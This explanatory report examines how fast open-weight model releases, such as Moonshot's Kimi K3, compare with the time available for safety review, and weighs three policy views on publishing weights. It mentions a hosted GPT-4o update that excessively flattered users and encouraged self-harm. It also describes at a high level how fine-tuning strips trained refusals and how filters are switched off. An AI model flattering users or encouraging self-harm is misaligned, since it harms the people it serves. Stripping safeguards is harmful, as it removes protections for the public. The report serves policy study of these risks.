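# How rapid open-weight model releases affect safety review and the misuse of fine-tuned models

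## How an open-weight model goes from release to modified copies

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers of such models include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States. Other people then retrain the published models for new purposes, compress them to run on cheaper machines and sell access to them. Some also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the files after release, so a safety test can affect the decision to publish only if it finishes beforehand. The time available for such tests depends partly on how quickly developers release new models.

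### Weights, base models and post-training

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and what the model learns is stored in them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the stages of developing a model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions. In post-training, the developer turns it into a usable assistant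 by training it further on chosen datasets (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). The model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly at this stage.

From here on, "fine-tuning" means further training of a released model by anyone who holds the weights or rents access to training them. It is technically the same operation as the developer's post-training, since both adjust the model's weights, and it usually needs far less computing power than pre-training. Someone outside the company who has the weights can therefore undo the developer's post-training changes.

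Moonshot, a Beijing company, released both kinds of model together as Kimi K2 in July 2025. The South China Morning Post reported that Kimi-K2-Base was for researchers and builders who wanted full control over fine-tuning, while Kimi-K2-Instruct came post-trained for general chat. Several assistants can also be built from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six small base models with their post-trained versions. One of them, OLMo 3 7B, is the starting point for three separate lines of post-training: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base.

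"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach conditions. For example, Kimi K2's licence, as quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

### What the developer gives up

A developer may keep a model to itself, offer it through a chatbot, or let other companies' software send requests to it through a programming interface (an API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through that interface. In all these arrangements, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. Until then, the developer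 can update safety filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. After release, it can do none of these things to the copies that other people hold.

When a model runs on the developer's servers, a separate program called a filter checks every user's requests and the model's answers. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the filter off, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling such tools trivial. Refusals trained into the weights take more effort to remove, but fine-tuning can remove them too. The paper points to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. That figure counts published copies and does not measure how many people use them, or for what.

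Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate how a developer loses the ability to recall a model by publishing its weights. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers post weights.

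Hugging Face can still delete a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, though nobody has to install it.

The same lack of central control also makes open weights useful. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own computers and keep confidential records away from outside servers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but groups without that money can adapt a published one, for instance to a minority language that large companies neglect. Researchers can also inspect the weights directly. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

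### One release from start to finish

Before launching a model, developers typically alternate between post-training and internal tests until it meets their specifications. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model at the time. Moonshot first offered K3 as a hosted service and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Within days it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights is commercially attractive to a company in that position because other firms can then serve the model on their own machines.

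Moonshot deliberately left a gap between K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights. The team behind vLLM, free software that many companies use to run models, proposed the gap and Moonshot agreed, according to the team's preview of its K3 support (vLLM, 2026). When both releases fall on the same day, outside programmers face a deadline that keeps moving while the developer finishes its products, evaluations and safety work. With a gap, the developer can settle on the final version and the programmers can adapt their software to it. During those days, a few partners approved by both Moonshot and the vLLM team ran the release candidate. The trials vLLM described tested whether the software handled memory, heavy traffic and failures correctly. A gap like this also leaves time for a safety review, but only if someone uses it to conduct one.

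On 27 July the weights went up on Hugging Face as a download of 1.56 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced working support the same day, with commands that an operator could copy. The size follows mostly from simple arithmetic:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Four bits per weight is already a compressed format. At the 16 bits many models use, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. When a developer publishes weights in a larger format, outsiders often make smaller copies by rounding each number, which is called quantisation. Even a four-bit model may need converting to suit particular chips. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes such a conversion as a common early step for a hosting company, though K3's format made it unnecessary. Rounding can slightly change a model's behaviour, so a compressed copy is not exactly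 the model the developer tested.

Size also limits who can run a model. The simplest set-up that vLLM recommends for K3 uses eight of NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips, and the model barely fits on them. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Anyone can download the largest models, but running them takes access to a rack of expensive hardware or the money to rent one.

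Renting the model is easy because third parties offer it as a service. One of them, Baseten, had worked with pre-release versions of the software. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a host that served K3 on release day from the public download, without an agreement with Moonshot or an advance briefing. Moonshot cannot turn off the model on such a host, and the host largely decides for itself whether to filter or monitor requests.

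Tools for changing the model arrived just as fast. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes two programs that were ready on 27 July, SGLang for running K3 and Miles for training it further. The developers had already tested Miles in a 12-hour run of reinforcement learning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. K3's score on a 2024 American school mathematics contest rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. This change was harmless, and the team that made it had worked with Moonshot before the release. The run is evidence that the tools for modifying K3 worked on the first day, but it doesn't indicate how long it would take to remove the model's refusals.

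### New base models and post-trained updates

Two releases with similar names can differ greatly in how much is new. K3 was a new base model with a new architecture. LMSYS's programmers noted that most of their software already worked with its predecessor, K2.5, because K2.5 closely resembled models they supported, but K3 broke assumptions in almost every part of that software.

K3.1 Pro followed in October. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI calls this update "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" and credits its gains to much more post-training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. An update can thus affect safety in either direction, by adding abilities or removing them, without repeating the costly first stage of training.

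Some releases fall between a new base model and a fine-tune of an old one. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* describes a model that Moonshot made by continuing to pre-train the year-old Kimi-K2-Base on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which taught it far more than a new way of answering.

Whether only the post-training is new affects how releases should be counted and how much work each one creates for testers and modifiers. If only the post-training is new, a fine-tuning recipe (the reusable data, code and settings behind a given change) is more likely to work again with little alteration. Earlier test results are also a better guide, but they don't replace new tests, because post-training can add considerable ability.

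### Four durations

Four lengths of time recur in arguments about open-weight releases.

- The **release interval** is the time between two successive releases, counted either for one developer or for the whole field.
- The **review window** is the time testers have with a finished model before its weights are public.
- The **adaptation time** runs from publication of the weights to a working modified copy.
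- The **closed lead** is the time by which the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones.

The two Kimi releases give the first three of these a concrete shape.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 as a hosted service | 0 |
| 27 July | K3's weights become public; outside hosts and training tools start the same day | 11 |
| 23 October | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro as a hosted service | 99 |
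| 4 November | Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3.1 Pro's weights | 111 |

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were public on 5 November, so Moonshot met its second deadline or missed it by at most a day. The interval between the two weight releases was therefore about 100 days.

The time available to review K3 before its weights were released is harder to determine. Outsiders could query it through the hosted service for 11 days, while Moonshot's own staff and anyone it invited may have had longer. But a hosted service shows how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. Testing what K3 could do after hostile fine-tuning requires the weights or permission to train them, so outsiders without private access had no time to do this before the release.

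A group without early access would first have had to download the files, which takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. A training run like the one LMSYS reported would add 12 hours. A group that already had the hardware, data and a training recipe could therefore adapt the model within a day.

If an outside team had begun a 30-day evaluation on the day K3 launched, it would have finished on 15 August, 19 days after the weights became public and probably well after the first modified copies appeared. The team could still have warned hosts and users, or helped shape the tests for K3.1 Pro, but it would have been too late to delay the release of K3's weights. A 120-day evaluation would have ended after the successor's weights were out. A developer that releases models more often can still test each one for months if it prepares several at once. But waiting becomes a greater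 disadvantage, because a model in review loses ground to its rivals.

Closed models' lead over open-weight models is longer than the time it takes to adapt a released model. Bengio and colleagues estimated the lead at under a year in February 2026, and by October K3.1 Pro was close behind the top closed model on one independent index cited in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the lead is roughly the time available to prepare before a downloadable model has the same ability. The adaptation time is the further delay before a copy without refusals exists. The estimate of the lead comes from general benchmarks, so the lead may be longer or shorter for a particular ability, such as finding software flaws.

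## Three views on fast open-weight releases

People disagree about whether Moonshot should have published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the hosted launch. Some think that nobody can examine a model properly in that time, or undo a mistake once the weights are public. Others think a single release usually changes little, because people can already download models almost as capable. A third group would keep the hosted phase but make publication depend on what testers and defenders learn during it.

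Hardly anyone asks for a general ban on open weights, and the researchers who worry most about them also describe large benefits. People mostly disagree about what a developer needs to know before publishing weights, and what it should do when it doesn't know.

### Releases outrun review

On the first view, testing should finish before publication, and a developer should withhold a capable model if the results are missing or alarming. Supporters argue that a developer cannot recall published weights, that anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards, and that new models appear faster than testers can examine them.

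In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Stephen Casper gives figures for the second premise. Developers can try to train a model so that its refusals resist later fine-tuning, but according to Casper, the best methods withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. He found some 7,000 models without safeguards on Hugging Face by searching for "uncensored" and "abliterated", two common labels for such models. Casper and colleagues conclude that hardening a model can only make its safeguards harder to remove.

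A test of the published model therefore covers only one version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) calls the original model A and its modified copies A₁ to Aₙ. A can pass an evaluation that some of the copies would fail, and no one is required to test the copies before using them. Developers can partly close this gap with worst-case testing, in which they remove the model's refusals and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

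The third premise involves speed. Casper writes that a new leading open-weight model has come out every few weeks since DeepSeek's R1. Suppose one comes out every 21 days, and a single outside team needs 30 days for each evaluation and can't start before release. Its first result comes 30 days after release. The tenth model comes out on day 189, but the team doesn't finish testing it until day 300, 111 days after release. A second team would clear the backlog, but every result would still come 30 days after release unless the teams got access earlier.

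Competition makes it harder for one careful developer to solve the problem alone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, compares two models from that year. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. The report acknowledges that those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison is poor evidence that R1 was dangerous. It does illustrate how one company can restrict a model while another publishes one of similar general ability.

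In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also note that OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

People who hold this view draw different conclusions from it. Casper says the benefits of open weights are hard to overstate, and he asks for research on cleaner training data, tests that include tampering, and better tracking of modified copies. Özcan and her co-authors go further and want release decisions to depend on demonstrated safety. They accept that some future models may never qualify, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They are also not reassured by the lack of a catastrophe so far, because the first clear sign that a model was too dangerous might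 be its misuse.

A sceptic can accept all three premises and still think it reasonable to wait before campaigning for restrictions, provided that harm grows gradually. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one 1,000 times as effective, and that most bioterrorists so far have killed nobody. Criminals will also use open models for hacking, probably sooner. The essay predicts that governments will react forcefully to the first small disasters, and that campaigning for restrictions before then would lose a lot of goodwill and fail. It concedes that the argument has a weakness, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attempted attack during the short period when AI would make one only slightly worse.

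The first premise also weighs against waiting for a serious incident before banning releases. A ban would stop later releases, but the model behind the incident would stay in circulation, as would everything developers published while the government was deciding. If the decision took six months and a leading model arrived every 21 days, eight more would be out. Waiting is safe only if the risk from the last model published before the ban is tolerable, and a faster pace makes that less likely.

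### Each release adds little

The second view starts from a different question: what does this particular release let people do that they couldn't do before? Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For a single release, let R(B) be the risk from everything people can already use, which is the baseline. Let R(B + M) be the risk once model M is available as well. Then

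marginal risk of M = R(B + M) − R(B).

The absolute risk is the total, R(B + M). Researchers can seldom estimate it well because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. They can more easily compare two models on the same test.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for such an analysis, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Take the claim that a new open model will help criminals write fraudulent emails. An analyst following the framework would

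1. specify the threat: who would send the emails, to whom, and how the model would help;
2. estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models;
3. examine the existing defences, such as spam filters;
4. present evidence of how much the released weights would add;
5. ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. This does not show that the marginal risk is small. They concluded that, for several kinds of misuse, the research of the time was not enough to determine how large it was.

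The argument for release is that if people can already download a model of equal ability, withholding the new one prevents little harm, because someone who cannot get it will use the old one. Withholding it also deprives everyone else of the benefits. Two developers have reasoned partly in this way. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI gave such comparisons more weight than it had for earlier releases, because it could do so little after publication. Thinking Machines, an American company, relied mainly on a comparison with existing open models when it released its model Inkling.

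Much of the case for open-weight releases concerns defence. On 24 July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also consider it dangerous to depend on a few closed models, because outsiders may not notice when one fails or is breached.

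Although both sell mostly closed models, Google and OpenAI soon joined; Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Many of the companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. For instance, NVIDIA sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones.

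A bolder version of the view supports open release even when no comparable open model exists. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, defends openness by default even for the most capable models. Its author would restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means, and would require confident evidence of that risk. The author sees the model's developer as one safeguard among many. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. The author warns that if capable models stay closed, workers and public agencies will have to rent an essential technology from a handful of firms.

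The commentary's author would still accept a rule that developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for publishing. This position is closer to the first view than the rhetoric on either side suggests, since both allow for tests before publication. They differ when the tests are inconclusive, in which case Özcan and her co-authors would hold the model back and the commentary's author would publish it.

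#### The American finding of 2024

The second view had official support in the United States two years before the letter. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), assesses the marginal risk of open weights for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The agency found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than sources already on the internet. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It found the marginal risk for cyberattacks uncertain. According to Toh and Jain, the report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build up its ability to monitor the models and act if necessary.

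That finding was about the models of 2024. NTIA warned that later models might pose more risk, especially if they became much better at multi-step reasoning, which they have. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. An analyst who repeated NTIA's comparison today would be comparing much stronger open and closed models.

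#### Whether wide access favours defenders

In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its assumption about defence. He argued that wide access to a capability may help attackers more than defenders, and his most worrying example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

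Defenders of open release can point to NTIA's observation about physical obstacles, which would slow even an attacker with perfect instructions. Their case is stronger in software, because owners can use the same capability as attackers to find flaws and then repair them. But owners have to install the repairs, and an attacker can exploit many unpatched systems at once.

Amodei would settle such questions by testing models before release. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but the balance also depends on facts outside the model, including how fast a country can produce a vaccine and how many hospitals will update their software, that these tests can't determine.

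### The moving baseline

When reviewers judge a model by its marginal risk, each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a weakness that grows more serious as releases come faster. In a hypothetical test that scores dangerous abilities from 0 to 100, the best open-weight model scores 40, and a rule allows any release that exceeds the best open model by no more than 3 points. If ten developers then publish in turn and each adds 2 points, the rule allows every release, and the best score rises to 60.

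| Release | Score | Gain over the best open model | Gain over the original 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| 5th | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| 10th | 60 | 2 | 20 |

Every release passes, but together they raise the score by 20 points, almost seven times the increase permitted for a single release. If the rule had compared each model with the original score of 40, the second release would already have failed.

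If a new model comes out every 21 days, the tenth comes out about six months (189 days) after the first. With a new model every 100 days, reaching the tenth would take about two and a half years. The rule permits the same total number of releases on either schedule, but defenders have about a fifth as much time to adapt on the faster one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes as more dangerous models are released. The paper documents that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the gradual rise in risk "risk creep" and treats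 the choice of baseline as an open question.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six large developers referred to rivals' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would do so only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The paper contrasts such provisions with aviation, where no airline could expect a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

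They also question whether a second model of equal ability adds nothing. For misuse, that holds only if wrongdoers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining the two. The ease of switching matters particularly for open weights. If the best existing model needs eight data-centre chips and a new one with the same danger score runs on a laptop, the gain on the test is zero, but far more people can now use the ability.

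Even a scheme that adjusts the amount of review can have the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive review for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well behind. If closed models improve quickly, an open model with a given dangerous ability moves into a category with lighter review even though it hasn't changed.

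Defenders of marginal risk have good replies. First, the baseline moves because the world has changed. If the tenth developer withholds a model that scores 60, wrongdoers can still use one that scores 58. Withholding it prevents a rise of only 2 points, but a fixed baseline would credit the developer with preventing 20. Second, defences also change. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to shift as both models and protections developed, so a score of 60 against well-patched software might do less harm than 40 did before. Third, test points are not units of harm, and a rise from 40 to 60 may cross no important threshold. Finally, the Frontier Model Forum observes that fixed standards could handicap a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

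The first reply is sound for a developer that has no influence on its rivals. It doesn't hold for a government, or for a group of developers that could agree on a common limit, because they in effect choose the whole sequence of ten. It is also weak for a developer whose own previous model set the baseline. The online essay *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, and that a tenth of a very large risk may still be too much.

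A rule could combine both measurements. In the example, it might allow a gain of 3 points over the best open model but also set a ceiling of 50. The first five releases would then pass and the sixth would not. Choosing the ceiling is the hard part because it requires a judgement about absolute risk, which marginal analysis was meant to avoid. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends something more modest, that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

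### Opening a model in stages

The third view is that a developer should widen access gradually, stop if the evidence is unfavourable, and publish the weights only as the last step. Its premises are that open weights bring real benefits, that their risks depend on the surrounding defences as well as the model, and that limited access can both reveal those risks and strengthen the defences.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives the most detailed version of this view. The company would use several kinds of access and, at each point, choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

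| Who gets access | Form of access | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Queries to a hosted model | They find weaknesses, patch systems and anticipate misuse |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tuning on the provider's machines | They build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Direct study of the model's internals | They learn how easily safeguards fail and what the model can do without them |
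| The public | Monitored use of a hosted model | The developer sees patterns of misuse that may appear once controls come off |
| Anyone | Downloadable weights | People can run, inspect and change the model freely |

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of the first kind. It gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. This resembles an established practice in computer security: someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before making the flaw public.

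Thinking Machines acknowledges that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary queries do, though the provider can still intervene. The company says hosted fine-tuning keeps most of the benefits of openness, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it operates such a service, Tinker. Some users would gain little from hosted fine-tuning, such as a hospital that cannot send confidential records to an outside server.

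Casper describes a different intermediate form, split deployment. The developer publishes some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its own server, so nobody can run the complete model without the developer's cooperation. Researchers have not yet made the method secure and efficient enough to compete with ordinary releases.

#### Tiers for different models

A tiered system assigns each model a level of access according to its risk, whereas a staged release changes access to one model over time. Özcan and her co-authors would leave most models open. They propose that only credentialed researchers be allowed to download models that are above a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, as with medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they never hold the weights.

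Toh and Jain propose three tiers based on purpose. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and open weights. Models for research and development would come with registration and usage rules that tighten as ability rises. The public could not download frontier models, and only vetted organisations could use them. An assessor would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system would then go in the highest tier that any one score indicates, so a moderately capable system that can act for long periods without supervision could be placed in the top tier.

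The two approaches can lead to different outcomes for the same model. Thinking Machines expects that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish as defences improve. In a tiered system with fixed thresholds, such a model would stay in its tier until someone revised the thresholds.

#### What would justify the next step

Thinking Machines has not yet answered the central questions: what evidence should justify a move, how to weigh uncertainty, what should pause progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later.

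Some requirements follow from the purpose of each stage. If defenders get early access to repair software, the relevant measure is the share of serious flaws they have repaired. Suppose they find 1,000 and can fix 50 a day, so the job takes 20 days. After 11 days, the length of K3's hosted phase, 450 would remain. Publishing on a date fixed in advance would ignore the remaining flaws. Moonshot announced its deadline for K3's weights at the hosted launch, so the deadline did not depend on anything learned during the hosted phase.

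For the researchers' stage, the obvious evidence is a test of the model with its refusals removed. The developer could compare the result with existing open models and with a fixed limit, so that the baseline does not shift as new models are released.

If many people try to use the publicly hosted model for serious attacks and partly succeed, the developer has a strong reason not to release the weights. Seeing few such attempts is weaker evidence that release is safe, because careful attackers know the provider is monitoring use and may wait for the weights.

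A supporter of the second view would object that these measures may only cause delay. While one developer works through its release stages, a rival can publish an equally capable model, as happened after gpt-oss. Vetting also gives a few companies control over who can study the technology and build with it. Thinking Machines itself notes that researchers discovered how shallow refusals are only because they could examine open weights directly, and many of them might not have been approved as users.

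The best reply is that a delay can be useful even if it is short and only one developer delays, because flaws that defenders repair during a hosted phase stay repaired when a rival publishes a similar model. This benefit requires that the developer has a lead and that defenders work faster than competitors. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages must move quickly or the lessons will be out of date. A developer whose rivals are only weeks behind may have time for little more than the first stage.

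### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against dependence on a few companies, but much of it is about questions that evidence can answer.

- **How often do substantially stronger open models appear?** A stream of minor updates would move the baseline more slowly than a stream of new base models.
- **How soon does a working copy without refusals follow, and how much ability does it keep?** If removing safeguards takes months or ruins the model, defenders have time after publication. If it takes a day, nearly all the useful preparation must come before.
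- **What do developers test before publishing?** The second view needs real comparisons with existing models, with refusals removed. Without them, "adds little" is only an assumption.
- **Can developers keep dangerous abilities out of the weights?** If so, stripping away the refusals would expose much less, and the first view would lose part of its second premise.
- **What have people done with modified models?** Attacks that existing tools could not have supported would count heavily against the second view. A lack of recorded cases would count for it only if investigators could usually tell which model an attacker had used.
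- **Who gains more from wide access, attackers or defenders?** The answer may differ between software, where owners can repair a flaw within days, and biology, where a vaccine can take years.

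## How often new open-weight models appear, and why

Strong open-weight models now come out every few weeks, mainly because more companies publish them. The main developers have not clearly shortened the time between their own releases, and their new base models have come about six to sixteen months apart.

### Intervals at each developer

The table lists large open-weight models from four Chinese developers, starting with DeepSeek's V3 at the end of 2024. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models and records their release dates. In the last column, a model counts as a new base if its size or main version number changed. This is only a rough guide, since developers number their models as they like.

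| Developer | Model | Weights public | Days since previous model listed | New base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | – | Yes |
| | K2-0905 | 5 September 2025 | 56 | No |
| | K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 62 | No |
| | K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 82 | Partly |
| | K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 83 | Partly |
| | K3 | 27 July 2026 | 98 | Yes |
| | K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 100 | No |
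| DeepSeek | V3 | 26 December 2024 | – | Yes |
| | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 25 | No |
| | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 128 | No |
| | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 187 | No |
| | V4 | 24 April 2026 | 144 | Yes |
| | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October 2026 | 176 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | – | Yes |
| | GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | About 2 months | No |
| | GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 83 | No |
| | GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 51 | Yes |
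| | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 55 | No |
| | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 70 | No |
| | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | About 2 months | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | April 2025 | – | Yes |
| | Qwen3-235B-2507 | 25 July 2025 | About 3 months | No |
| | Qwen3.5 | 15 February 2026 | 205 | Yes |

The intervals between Moonshot's releases grew from 56 days to 100. Z.ai's varied between 51 and 83 days without a clear trend, and DeepSeek's were mostly longer. Some of these intervals are overstated because the table omits models. For example, DeepSeek published V3.1 between R1-0528 and V3.2, and Moonshot AI lists a coding model, K2.7 Code, whose number places it between K2.6 and K3. But adding one or two missing models would not make Moonshot's intervals shorten steadily.

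American developers have published large open models less regularly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture from October 2026, includes a timeline of key releases that lists nothing from OpenAI after gpt-oss in August 2025. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), also from October 2026, describes a "long awaited" update to NVIDIA's mid-sized Nemotron model and the release of Beam 1.0 from the start-up Reflection. Companies with one large release, such as Reflection (Beam 1.0) and Thinking Machines (Inkling), have no interval between releases to measure, but their models still add to the total that testers face.

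The total can rise even if nobody works faster. On average, the models in the table came 80 days apart at Moonshot, 132 at DeepSeek and, for the exactly dated releases, 65 at Z.ai. Rates add, so together these three companies produced a model about every 28 days:

1/80 + 1/132 + 1/65 ≈ 1/28.

A fourth company releasing a model every 80 days would shorten the average time between releases to 21 days, even if the other three kept their schedules. A tester covering all four companies would then have three weeks per model, compared with nearly three months for one who follows only Moonshot.

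Releases also bunch together. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten new designs, five of which came out between 12 and 17 February 2026, just after Z.ai published GLM-5 on 11 February. In July, Moonshot launched K3 three days before Alibaba previewed the similarly large Qwen 3.8, and Tunguz (2026) expected DeepSeek's V4 to leave its preview phase the same month. A testing team staffed for the average release rate would fall behind in such weeks.

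The acceleration is much weaker if we count only the most important models. Lambert's timeline lists four in 2023, four in 2024, six in 2025 and four in 2026 by late October. The selection reflects one expert's judgment, but it is useful evidence that breakthroughs don't arrive every month.

### New bases and updates

The idea that a new base model takes about a year fits Moonshot best, with 381 days between the release of K2's weights and K3's. DeepSeek took 484 days to go from V3 to V4, Alibaba about ten months from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, and Z.ai between six and seven months from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which Brand and Lambert describe as a new size, came less than six months after V4, so a new base can also follow quickly.

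Between new base models, developers released updates to existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 used the same training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, as expected if they share a base. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5 is nearly twice that for K2, because Moonshot trained the K2 base further.

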